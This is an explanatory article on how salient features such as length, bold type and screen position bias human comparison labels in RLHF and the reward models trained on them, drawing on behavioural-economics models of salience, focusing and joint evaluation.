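# Salience effects in human comparison judgments and their imprint on reward models

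## What are comparison labels, reward models and salience?

Companies train chat models partly on human choices between two answers. A person reads a question and two candidate replies and picks the better one. Each choice is a comparison label. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to predict which answer people will prefer, and the chat model then trains to score well on those predictions. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only as well as the labels track which answer is better. Psychologists and economists have found that people choosing among options give extra weight to salient features, meaning those that stand out. In a pair of answers, these may be the length, the bold type or the position on the screen. If so, the reward model partly learns what caught people's attention.

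The prompt is the text a user sends to the model. A labeler is a person who judges model answers for training or evaluation. The labeler sees a response pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. A comparison label is the record of that pick.

### From a pick to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After this stage alone, it is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a large model at this stage was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about an executive order, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training gave only his name and the dates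 of his two terms.

RLHF is one of those later stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it learns to reply to questions. The model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and labelers say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called the score. In the last step, they train the policy, which is the language model whose answers users will see. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from, because a policy that moves too far can produce poor answers that get high scores.

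The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors did the labeling, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of labelers they had never seen. A reward model therefore predicts a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would, and is wrong on more than a quarter of comparisons.

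Since 2022, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. Much recent training uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, but developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the company engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for that model's later training. Lambert notes that it is not public how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but the labels matter just as much. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives Direct Preference Optimization as an example of this approach.

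A comparison label holds very little information. Some labeling screens offer a scale, and one that Anthropic used in early work had eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Before training the reward model, Anthropic reduced each rating to which answer won. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that labelers work under time pressure and may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

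### How many picks become one score

Labelers never write down a score. The reward model has to infer one from wins and losses, much as a chess rating comes out of games. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

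If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. If A scores 0.405 higher, then $e^{-0.405}$ is about 0.667, and 1 divided by 1.667 gives 60%. A difference of 1.1 corresponds to 75%, and 2.2 to 90%.

The formula also runs backwards, and training uses it in that direction. Suppose 100 labelers see the same pair and 60 pick A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. A reward model that fits this pair perfectly will put A's score 0.405 above B's. In practice most pairs get only one label or a few, and the model has to share what it learns across all of them. For each pair, training minimizes the quantity

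$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

which is small when the chosen answer already has much the higher score and large when the model has the order wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The calculation also uses only which answer each labeler picked, not the reason. If 60 of 100 labelers picked A because it was right, the gap between the two scores is 0.405. The gap is also 0.405 if the answers were equally good and ten of those 60 picked A for its tidy headings. The reward model can distinguish these cases only if correctness and tidy headings vary separately in other pairs in the data.

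### What makes something stand out

In psychology, a thing is salient when it draws attention automatically, whatever the person is trying to do. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022), a review of the idea in economics, gives the example of a red jacket among black tuxedos at a cocktail party, which a guest reaching for a drink notices without looking for it. Attention then affects choice because people overweight the attributes they notice and underweight the rest, an effect economists have turned into a formal theory of choice. For comparison labels, a working definition of salience is the degree to which an attribute stands out, by contrast with the alternative or by its appearance, and so draws attention.

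Contrast comes from setting the options side by side. Bordalo and colleagues imagine a shopper choosing between two laptops, one of them more expensive and much better looking. The difference in design draws the shopper's attention away from the price. Length can work the same way when someone compares two answers. A 300-word answer stands out as long next to a 100-word answer, but not next to another 300-word answer.

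Bold text, a heading or a position in the middle of the screen draws the eye through its appearance, whatever the other answer looks like. In the economists' terms, this is closest to prominence. They also treat surprise, the contrast between what a person sees and what they remember as normal, as a source of salience. Appearance involves some contrast too, since bold type stands out against the plain words around it, but giving both answers the same feature usually shows whether its salience depends on a difference between them. Length stops standing out when both answers are long, while bold phrases still draw the reader's eye when both answers contain them.

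The following invented pair is based on Lambert's question about 2006. The prompt is a question about who was president of the United States that year and when he left office.

> **Answer A**
>
> George W. Bush was president in 2006. He left office on January 20, 2009.

> **Answer B**
>
> **The 2006 presidency at a glance**
> - **President:** George W. Bush, 43rd president of the United States
> - **Background:** Republican, former governor of Texas
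> - **Terms served:** two, after wins in 2000 and 2004
> - **Left office:** January 20, 2008, when his successor took the oath

Answer A is right. Answer B gets the date wrong by a year, and the date is half of what the prompt asked for. But B has 42 words to A's 14, and its bold labels make it look as if someone checked it. A labeler with forty more pairs to judge could easily pick B.

That pick would be a case of salience distortion, a change in choice that happens because the judge gives what stands out more weight than they would on reflection. Attention to salient things is often useful, and a labeler may have good reason to want a longer answer or a list. If the labeler thinks it over and still values B's extra background, choosing B expresses a preference. If they would switch to A once someone pointed out the date, choosing B was a mistake by their own standard, but it produces the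 same label.

### The answer, the screen and the highlighter

Things can stand out in three different places, and each place has its own route into training.

Length, lists and bold type are properties of an answer that researchers call surface features when they can change while the substance stays the same. The reward model receives them as part of the text, including the characters that mark a phrase as bold, so it can learn a preference for them directly. Length bias is a preference for longer answers when the substance is equal, and format bias is a preference for more formatted answers under the same condition.

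The reward model receives only the prompt and one answer at a time, not the position or layout of the answers on the labeler's screen. Suppose labelers favor whichever answer appears on the left. If the software assigns sides at random, this bias helps each answer as often as it hurts it, so it only adds noise to the reward model's training data. But if the newest model's answers always appear on the left, they will win more comparisons than their quality warrants. Lambert describes the design of these screens as more of an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes to them affect labelers' choices.

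In the remaining case, a colleague, a piece of software or an AI assistant highlights a passage before the labeler decides. The highlight, like the layout, disappears before training, but the passage remains in the text. The effect on the label depends largely on which passage is highlighted. Highlighting "January 20, 2008" in Answer B would probably lead the labeler to the correct label, but highlighting "43rd president of the United States", which is true but irrelevant, might make a wrong label more likely.

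### Why more labels do not cure a shared lean

Labelers also make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a line, losing concentration or clicking the wrong button. Metrologists have long distinguished such errors from biases. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, with an average generally assumed to be zero. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy.

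*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that stressful working conditions might shift what labelers reward. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in real systems, the paper says, but its arithmetic applies to any shared shift, including one caused by salience. Suppose labelers would otherwise split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the labels come from people whose chance of picking the first answer has risen by 15 percentage points. The first answer's pooled share rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this share exactly scores the first answer about 0.12 higher than the second.

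With 100 independent labels, the observed share typically misses the underlying one by about 5 points through chance alone, so a lean of 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 labels, the typical miss is half a point, and the estimate settles on 53%. The extra labels reduce the scatter but not the lean, which now looks like a solid finding.

Occasional careless clicks weaken a preference without reversing it, while a bias toward formatting can put the worse answer ahead. If labelers prefer A 60% of the time but hit the wrong button on one pick in ten, the recorded share tends toward 58%, and the score difference shrinks from 0.405 to about 0.32. A stays ahead, but collecting more data does not restore the original difference. Even a small formatting bias can matter if it is consistent. A shift of three percentage points has little effect on one pair, but when it occurs on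 every pair where one answer has more bold type, it adds a steady bonus for bold type to the reward. Training the policy on that reward can then make bold type even more common.

Whether disagreement among labelers is mostly random or mostly systematic depends on the task. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that where one answer is clearly better, disagreement is mainly random error and pooling judgments recovers the signal. On ambiguous or value-laden questions, they argue, people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Removing the least consistent labelers from two existing datasets of human judgments flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were purely random, the averages should have stayed roughly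 the same. The result is only suggestive, because removing people also changes whose values the panel represents, and judging harm is quite different from choosing between two answers about a president.

Agreement among labelers doesn't offer much protection either. Developers often use it to check quality, and it does catch carelessness. But if the same bulleted list draws most labelers' attention, their labels will agree more because of it. A dataset in which nine in ten labelers chose Answer B would easily pass the check, even if the list was the reason they chose it.

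## How does behavioral economics explain the pull of what stands out?

Economists explain the pull of a salient feature as a change in the weights a person gives to features, which lasts only during the choice and leaves their tastes unchanged. Theories differ on what changes the weights. In some, it is how far each option is from the average, and in others, it is the spread between the best and worst options. Psychologists have also modeled the effect of where a person is looking.

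### The same wines in a shop and a restaurant

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) begins with a shopper who likes a French syrah about 50% better than an Australian shiraz. In a wine shop, the syrah costs $20 and the shiraz $10, and the shopper buys the shiraz. A few weeks later, a restaurant lists the same bottles at $60 and $50, and the shopper orders the syrah, even though the price gap is still $10.

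The paper values the syrah's quality at 30 dollars and the shiraz's at 20. A buyer without any distortion compares quality minus price, which is 10 for both bottles in the shop and −30 for both in the restaurant. The negative values imply that the diner would do better buying neither, but the example assumes that one of the wines gets bought. Such a buyer is indifferent in both places, so any preference between the wines must come from salience.

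The model first constructs a reference good, an imaginary bottle with the average quality and average price of everything the buyer has in mind. That includes the bottles on offer and the same bottles at the prices the buyer expected. If the prices are what the buyer expected, the reference good is the average of the bottles on offer, with a quality of 25 in both places and a price of $15 in the shop and $55 in the restaurant.

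The next step measures how far each attribute lies from its reference level. Writing $q$ for an attribute's value and $\bar{q}$ for its average, one salience function in the paper is

$$\sigma(q, \bar{q}) = \frac{|q - \bar{q}|}{|q| + |\bar{q}|}$$

The numerator grows as the value moves away from the average, a property that economists call ordering. The denominator produces diminishing sensitivity, which means that the same gap counts for less when both numbers are large. A price $5 above an average of $15 is easy to notice, but $5 above an average of $55 is much less so. For the two wines the function gives these values:

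| | Salience of quality | Salience of price |
|---|---|---|
| Syrah in the shop | 5/55 = 0.09 | 5/35 = 0.14 |
| Shiraz in the shop | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| Syrah in the restaurant | 5/55 = 0.09 | 5/115 = 0.04 |
| Shiraz in the restaurant | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/105 = 0.05 |

For both bottles, price is more salient than quality in the shop but less salient in the restaurant. The wines are the same in both places, so quality is equally salient in each, and the reversal comes from price being less salient in the restaurant.

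The model then ranks each bottle's attributes by salience and multiplies the weight of the attribute with rank $r$ by $\delta^r$, where δ lies between 0 and 1. It rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If two attributes started with equal weight, the more salient one gets a weight of 1/(1+δ) and the other gets δ/(1+δ). When δ is 1, the buyer is undistorted and puts half the weight on each. As δ approaches 0, the buyer considers only the most salient attribute.

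If δ = 0.5, for example, the salient attribute gets two thirds of the weight. In the shop, the syrah is then worth 30/3 − 40/3, or −3.3, and the shiraz 20/3 − 20/3, or 0, so the buyer chooses the shiraz. In the restaurant, the syrah is worth 60/3 − 60/3, or 0, and the shiraz 40/3 − 50/3, or −3.3, so the diner chooses the syrah. The choice reverses in the same way for any δ below 1. Apart from a common scaling factor, the syrah's quality advantage counts as 10δ and its price disadvantage as 10 in the shop, but in the restaurant the advantage counts as 10 and the disadvantage as 10δ.

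With two options, the calculation simplifies to checking whether the better wine also offers more quality per dollar. If it does, quality is salient. The syrah offers 1.5 units of quality per dollar in the shop, against 2 for the shiraz, and 0.5 in the restaurant, against 0.4, so quality is salient only in the restaurant. The buyer therefore behaves like a bargain hunter, even though the model doesn't assume that people enjoy bargains for their own sake.

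The diner's choice also depends on the prices they expected. A diner who expects to pay $60 for the syrah and $50 for the shiraz chooses the syrah, the better wine, at those prices. If both bottles turn out to cost *s* dollars more, the reference price rises by only half of *s*, because it averages the expected and actual prices. Once *s* exceeds $15, price becomes the syrah's salient attribute and the diner switches to the cheaper shiraz.

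The wine story is a thought experiment, but Bordalo and colleagues connect it with survey evidence from Kahneman and Tversky. People were more willing to travel ten minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Diminishing sensitivity accounts for this, since $5 is a much larger share of the calculator's price than of the jacket's. One drawback of ranking the attributes is that a tiny change in price can swap their ranks and make the valuation jump. Bordalo and colleagues show that a smooth version of the weights avoids these jumps and keeps the main results under general conditions.

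### Does a wide spread make an attribute matter more?

In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013) assume that people give an attribute more weight when its range is wider, because a wider range attracts more attention. The range is the difference in utility between the best and worst options on that attribute, and the average plays no role. One of their examples comes from a study by Schkade and Kahneman, in which both Midwesterners and southern Californians wrongly predicted that Californians would be more satisfied with life. The two places differ much more in climate than in many other things that matter for a good life, so people thought about the climate. In the model, this error affects the choice of where to live but not how satisfied people are afterward, because someone who has moved to California rarely thinks about the weather in the Midwest.

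*A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) uses almost the same mathematics but assumes the opposite, that a wider range lowers the weight, because a fixed difference looks small beside larger ones. A $5,000 difference in salary seems large when a person's job offers run from $108,000 to $113,000, but minor when they run from $68,000 to $153,000.

Both models replace ordinary utility with a weighted sum,

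$$\sum_k w(\Delta_k)\, u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the utility from attribute $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is its range among the options. In the focusing model $w$ rises with the range, and in the relative thinking model it falls. Bushong and colleagues add the condition that $w(\Delta) \cdot \Delta$ must still rise, so that a big advantage always counts for more in total than a small one.

Suppose one option is better by 6 units on one attribute, and its rival is better by 2 units on each of three others. With equal weights, they tie. In a simple case of focusing, each attribute's weight equals its range, so the single large advantage counts for 36 and the three small ones for 12 in total. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration. In a simple case of relative thinking, the weight is one over the square root of the range, so the large advantage counts for about 2.4 and the small ones for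 about 4.2 in total. Relative thinking therefore favors the option with many modest advantages.

With only two options and two attributes, the disagreement does not affect choice. Each range is then just the difference between the two options, and under both theories the larger difference still decides which one is chosen. In the wine example, quality and price each have a range of 10 in both the shop and the restaurant, so both range theories predict that the buyer will be indifferent in either place. Explaining the reversal requires diminishing sensitivity to the level of prices, which only Bordalo and colleagues include.

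An experiment that tests focusing against relative thinking therefore needs a third option or more attributes. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) used a third option. According to the supplement, the experiment had 20 products, each with a lesser and a better version, such as a card for five or ten cinema visits or a supply of 100 or 300 chocolate truffles. Participants could choose either version or buy nothing. The prices depended on the most that participants had said they would pay in an earlier task, where a decision could actually be carried out.

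If the ten-visit card already costs more than a participant would pay, the standard theory says that raising its price further can only reduce the chance of a purchase. Focusing also predicts fewer purchases, because the wider spread of prices makes price matter more. Relative thinking predicts more purchases, because the five-visit card begins to look cheap. Somerville found that price increases of this kind did lead to more purchases. The estimates imply that adding a seemingly irrelevant option would make the average participant willing to pay around 17% more.

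Other experiments have supported focusing. In *Differences Attract* (Andersson and colleagues, 2021), people chose among streams of payments, with each payment date as an attribute. They were more likely to pick an option when the researchers added alternatives that widened the spread on its strongest attribute. The effect was smaller when participants saw numbers instead of graphs or had to wait before answering.

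Bushong and colleagues had suggested that both results could be true, because people may think in relative terms when a choice is simple but attend to the attributes that vary most when there are too many to keep track of. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this idea on 1,603 people, who ranked four contracts for small online jobs. Two contracts were the same for everyone, paying £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and £2.70 for 12 images. The other two were an obviously best and an obviously worst contract, which widened the range of pay to £0.10–£4.80 for half the participants and the range of work to 1–20 images for the other half. The averages stayed the same, so the model of Bordalo and colleagues predicts no effect.

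When the contracts listed only pay and images, 48.1% of the group with a wide range of work ranked the smaller job above the larger one, as did 47.3% of the group with a wide range of pay. This difference was not a detectable effect, though Bushong and colleagues had used a similar design and found an effect of about ten points in the direction that relative thinking predicts. Bondi and colleagues then added two other kinds of task to every contract. The shares became 43.4% in the group with a wide range of work and 30.5% in the group with a wide range of pay. The wide range of pay now drew people toward the better-paid job, as focusing predicts, with a difference of 12.9 points.

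Time pressure had a similar effect. Another group saw only pay and images but could earn a bonus for answering within 30 seconds, and it showed a focusing effect of 9.5 points. The difference from the unhurried group is less certain (p = 0.08), and the researchers designed this part after seeing the first results. Many attributes and little time are both common in labeling work, so focusing is the more plausible of the two range theories there.

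Range cannot be the whole explanation, however. A decoy is an option that few people want but that changes how the others look. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy within the range of the existing options. This lowered the relative share of people who chose the option the experiment tracked, although it should have had no effect if only the endpoints mattered.

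### Evidence counts for less while the eyes are elsewhere

The theories so far represent attention as weights on attributes and don't model where people look. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) models how people compare two snacks as their eyes move back and forth. In its attentional drift-diffusion model, a person keeps a running tally that starts at zero. Evidence for the left snack raises the tally, evidence for the right snack lowers it, and random noise shifts it every millisecond. The person chooses left if the tally reaches +1 and right if it reaches −1.

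What the person is looking at changes the speed and sometimes the direction of the tally. Let $r_L$ and $r_R$ be the values of the two snacks, $d$ a constant that sets the speed, and $\varepsilon_t$ the noise. While the person looks left, the tally follows

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(r_L - \theta r_R) + \varepsilon_t$$

and while the person looks right, it follows

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(\theta r_L - r_R) + \varepsilon_t$$

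The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts whichever snack the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, looking makes no difference, and if θ is 0, an option counts only while the person is looking at it.

The researchers fitted the model to the choices of 39 people. Each had rated 70 foods on a scale from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs, knowing they would eat the food they picked in one of those choices. The best-fitting θ for the group was 0.3. Fitted to each participant separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

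For example, if the left snack is worth 5, the right snack is worth 8 and θ is 0.3, the tally drifts toward the left snack at a rate proportional to 5 − (0.3 × 8) = 2.6 while the person looks at it. While they look at the right snack, the rate is (0.3 × 5) − 8 = −6.5, which moves the tally toward the right snack. With equal looking time, the person usually chooses the better snack. But if something keeps their eyes on the left snack for more than about 71% of the time, the average drift favors the worse one.

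The data showed the biases that the model predicts. People tended to choose the snack they had looked at last unless it was much worse, and they were more likely to pick a snack when they had looked at it longer. They looked left first on 74% of trials, and those who did so more often tended to choose the left snack more often (correlation 0.38). Overall, people picked the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time.

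In the eye-movement model, attention to an option makes people more likely to choose it, so a bright package could win a sale even if the shopper has no interest in brightness. The wine model instead gives more weight to whichever attribute stands out, which can hurt an option if that attribute is a high price. The eye-movement experiment used options with positive values, though, and looking longer at something unpleasant need not make it more attractive.

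People may look longer at what they already prefer. Krajbich and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since the first look landed on the better snack only about half the time and the length of a typical look didn't depend on how much the person liked the snack. But people may also look at an option after deciding and before pressing the key, which would produce a last-look bias even if looking had no influence on the decision. This explanation fits better with the finding that the last-look bias was no stronger when both snacks were highly rated, because discounting by θ should matter most for those pairs.

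Brain imaging gives some support to the view that looking influences choice. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in an area near the front of the brain's motor regions. Experiments that direct attention provide firmer evidence. Bordalo and colleagues cite research in which people told to think about how healthy a snack was became more likely to choose the healthier one.

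### Brightness, fruit and hiding places

In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2012) used brightness to direct attention. Seven hungry participants ranked 15 snacks, then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them. One snack in each pair stayed at full brightness, while the researchers dimmed the rest of the screen to 65%. The pictures appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds, and participants chose by moving their eyes toward the snack they wanted.

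Brightness influenced choices more than preference did at exposures shorter than 200 milliseconds. Preference was stronger at longer exposures, but brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds. Brightness mattered most when participants had no strong favorite. When they ranked the two snacks close together and the less preferred one was brighter, they picked it at least 40% of the time. When they strongly preferred the dimmer snack, they chose it more than 70% of the time at exposures of 300 milliseconds or longer.

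In a second experiment, five participants also had to keep a running count of color changes on the screen. With this distraction, the effect of brightness remained strong at every exposure time, up to 1.5 seconds. Samples of seven and five people are very small, though each person made enough choices for the researchers to measure individual behavior precisely. The larger limitation is the short exposures, since reading two long answers takes much more than 1.5 seconds. But distraction and weak preferences both increased the influence of brightness, and neither depends on such short exposures.

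Li and Camerer (2022), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, had people choose between sets of fruit. They assigned each set an artificial value, so there was a right answer, whereas a snack experiment has to rely on people's own rankings to determine which choice was a mistake. They scored the pictures with an algorithm trained to predict which parts of an image stand out. Although the design made these scores unrelated to the values, salience still led people into mistakes.

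Li and Camerer also studied games in which players choose a place in an image. Their earlier working paper, *Using Visual Salience in Empirical Game Theory* (Li and Camerer, 2019), reports that players trying to pick the same place succeeded more often when an image's salience was concentrated in a few spots, with a correlation of 0.64. Choosing salient places makes sense in this game because an obvious place is easy to agree on. In hide-and-seek, hiders have good reason to avoid obvious places, but they chose them more often anyway, which gave seekers an advantage.

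An item's size and position may influence where people look more than its brightness and color do. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 122 effect sizes from eye-tracking research, reports correlations with attention of 0.13 for visual salience, 0.35 for the size of an item's surface, and 0.43 for a central position. The correlation between attention and liking an option is 0.36. These figures concern what people look at, and the effect on what they choose could be smaller.

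### Do the lottery experiments measure salience or the display?

Bordalo and colleagues first developed their theory for choices between lotteries. Chance outcomes take the place of attributes, and an outcome stands out when the two lotteries pay very different amounts in it. The theory therefore makes the unusual prediction that rearranging which payoffs occur together can change the choice, even if each lottery keeps the same odds. Prospect theory, the best-known rival, values each lottery separately and so predicts no change.

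Take two invented lotteries that are both worth $3 on average. Lottery A pays $12 with a chance of 25%, and lottery B pays $4 with a chance of 75%. An experimenter can present them so that B always pays when A does:

| Chance | 25% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $4 | $4 | $0 |

Or B can pay exactly when A does not:

| Chance | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|
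| Lottery A | $12 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $0 | $4 |

The sharpest contrast is between $0 and $4 in the first table, which favors B, and between $12 and $0 in the second, which favors A. Salience theory therefore predicts that some people who choose B in the first table will choose A in the second. But B's $4 fills two columns in the first table and only one in the second. If people give more weight to a payoff they see twice, they will also switch from B to A, even if contrast has no effect.

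Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, point out that recent experiments supporting salience theory did not control for this second effect, called event-splitting. When they controlled for it, they found no systematic effect of which payoffs occurred together. Participants did respond to the display, mostly by overweighting payoffs that appeared in several columns. Ostermair (2021), in *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display format effects*, had registered a plan to test whether the predicted effect, which Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found in an experiment, would survive a control for display format.

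Tests of the lottery theory against its rivals are not very encouraging either. *Risk and Rationality* reports that prospect theory best describes participants' choices as a group, and rejects salience theory at that level. Balcombe, Fraser and Sharma (2020) examined choices between lotteries that showed only each lottery's own probabilities, without a table of joint outcomes. Only a minority of people consistently behaved as salience theory proposes.

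This criticism does not apply to the experiments with snacks and fruit, which used no tables of outcomes. A payoff that appears twice is easier to notice, so event-splitting could also count as a case of prominence, which Bordalo and colleagues consider a source of salience. But the salience function measures only the distance between values, not how often a value appears on the page, so it could not have predicted what Loewenfeld and Zheng found.

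## What does salience theory predict when the options are two AI answers?

An AI answer has no price, but a labeler may still have to weigh one attribute against another, such as accuracy against detail. The wine model applies with little change and shows how salience distortion can reverse the labeler's choice.

In this invented example, Answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for detail, while Answer B scores 8 and 6. The scores measure how much the labeler values each attribute, not the number of words or errors. On reflection, the labeler would weight accuracy at 0.7 and detail at 0.3. A is then worth (0.7 × 9) + (0.3 × 4) = 7.5 and B is worth 7.4, so A narrowly wins.

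The average accuracy of the pair is 8.5 and the average detail is 5. The salience function from the wine example gives A's detail a salience of 1/9, or 0.11, and its accuracy 0.5/17.5, or 0.03. For B the values are 0.09 and 0.03. Detail is therefore the more salient attribute of both answers, so the parameter δ shrinks the weight on accuracy. With δ = 0.5, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.35, while the weight on detail stays at 0.3. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.54 for accuracy and 0.46 for detail. B is now worth about 7.08 and A about 6.69.

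Before rescaling, A's one-point lead in accuracy counts for 0.7δ and B's two-point lead in detail counts for 0.6. B therefore wins whenever δ is below 6/7, or about 0.86, so the result doesn't require a severe distortion. If the values were used as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of labelers choosing A would fall from 52.5% at δ = 1 to 40.5% at δ = 0.5.

The model of Bordalo and colleagues assumes that the buyer knows every attribute of every option and only weights them wrongly, which fits labeling badly. The labeler in the example knows that A is more accurate and picks B anyway. A real labeler may pick B because they never found its error, and the cause is then missing information rather than a distorted weight. Salience could contribute to that too, if the extra detail draws attention away from checking, but the formula doesn't cover it.

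### Twenty more units of detail

Suppose both answers gain 20 units of detail, so that A has 24 and B has 26. The labeler's considered preference doesn't change, since A still leads by 0.1. But the average detail is now 25, so diminishing sensitivity lowers the salience of detail to about 0.02 for both answers, below the 0.03 for accuracy. Accuracy is now the salient attribute, and A wins at any value of δ.

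| | Considered value | Value with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, detail 4 | 7.5 | 6.69 |
| Answer B, detail 6 | 7.4 | 7.08 |
| Answer A, detail 24 | 13.5 | 11.65 |
| Answer B, detail 26 | 13.4 | 11.18 |

Detail remains salient for both answers until each has gained 11 units, and accuracy is salient for both once each has gained more than 13. Bordalo and colleagues point out that the same effect explains why a buyer may pay $17,500 for a car with a radio instead of $17,000 for one without, yet refuse to spend $500 on a radio after agreeing to buy the car.

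For length, this implies that the ratio matters as well as the difference. A 200-word answer should stand out as long next to a 100-word one, but a 1,100-word answer should hardly stand out next to a 1,000-word one. In the strict form of the theory, 1,000 words against 500 should be exactly as noticeable as 200 against 100, even though the difference is five times as large. This form also assumes that multiplying a value and its average by the same number leaves salience unchanged. Bordalo and colleagues support this assumption with psychological research suggesting that people compare quantities by their ratios, but they don't claim that it holds everywhere. Adding a constant to the denominator of the salience function would keep the car radio effect and make 1,000 words against 500 stand out somewhat more than 200 against 100.

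People who analyze comparison data have independently made a similar choice. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers. To separate style from substance in its rankings, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. They do this because answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) are roughly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, and like the salience function it depends only on the ratio. Choosing this formula was a modeling decision, not a test of whether the ratio predicts votes better than the plain difference does.

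### One dictionary or two

The wine model assumes that the buyer can tell how good each attribute is. People often can't unless they have something to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the like-new one. The difference between the two groups who saw one dictionary was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing both and seeing one was (p < 0.001).

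Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone judging one dictionary alone therefore relies on the cover. When the two dictionaries are side by side, the number of entries becomes easy to judge and gains weight. Psychologists call these situations separate and joint evaluation. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein use the same idea in a review to explain reversals from many studies.

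Another of Hsee's experiments varied what people knew about the rating scale. Students priced two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. Distortion ratings of 0.003% and 0.01% meant little to them, and their preference reversed between joint and separate evaluation in the usual way. Other students also learned that most players had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. Their preference didn't reverse, and they offered more for the player with the better sound in both joint and separate evaluation.

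A labeler choosing between two answers is in joint evaluation, so attributes that are hard to judge alone, often including accuracy, should gain weight. This can help, as in the earlier example of two answers about the 2006 president. A labeler who saw only the wrong departure date might accept it, but seeing two different dates shows that at least one is wrong. Length can also be hard to judge alone, because few people know how many words a question needs, but it is easy to see which of two answers is longer. Which attribute gains more weight depends on which is easier to compare in that pair. Contradictory dates make accuracy easy to compare, but a non-expert reading two explanations of a medical condition may have little to compare except length.

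Hsee (1998) gives an example that is closer to a long answer with some mistakes in it. People who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set contained the same 24. When people saw both sets side by side, the preference reversed. By analogy, comparing two answers could favor one that adds useful material along with a few errors. The larger dinnerware set is clearly the right choice because its owner can throw the broken pieces away, but a reader has to recognize a false claim before discarding it.

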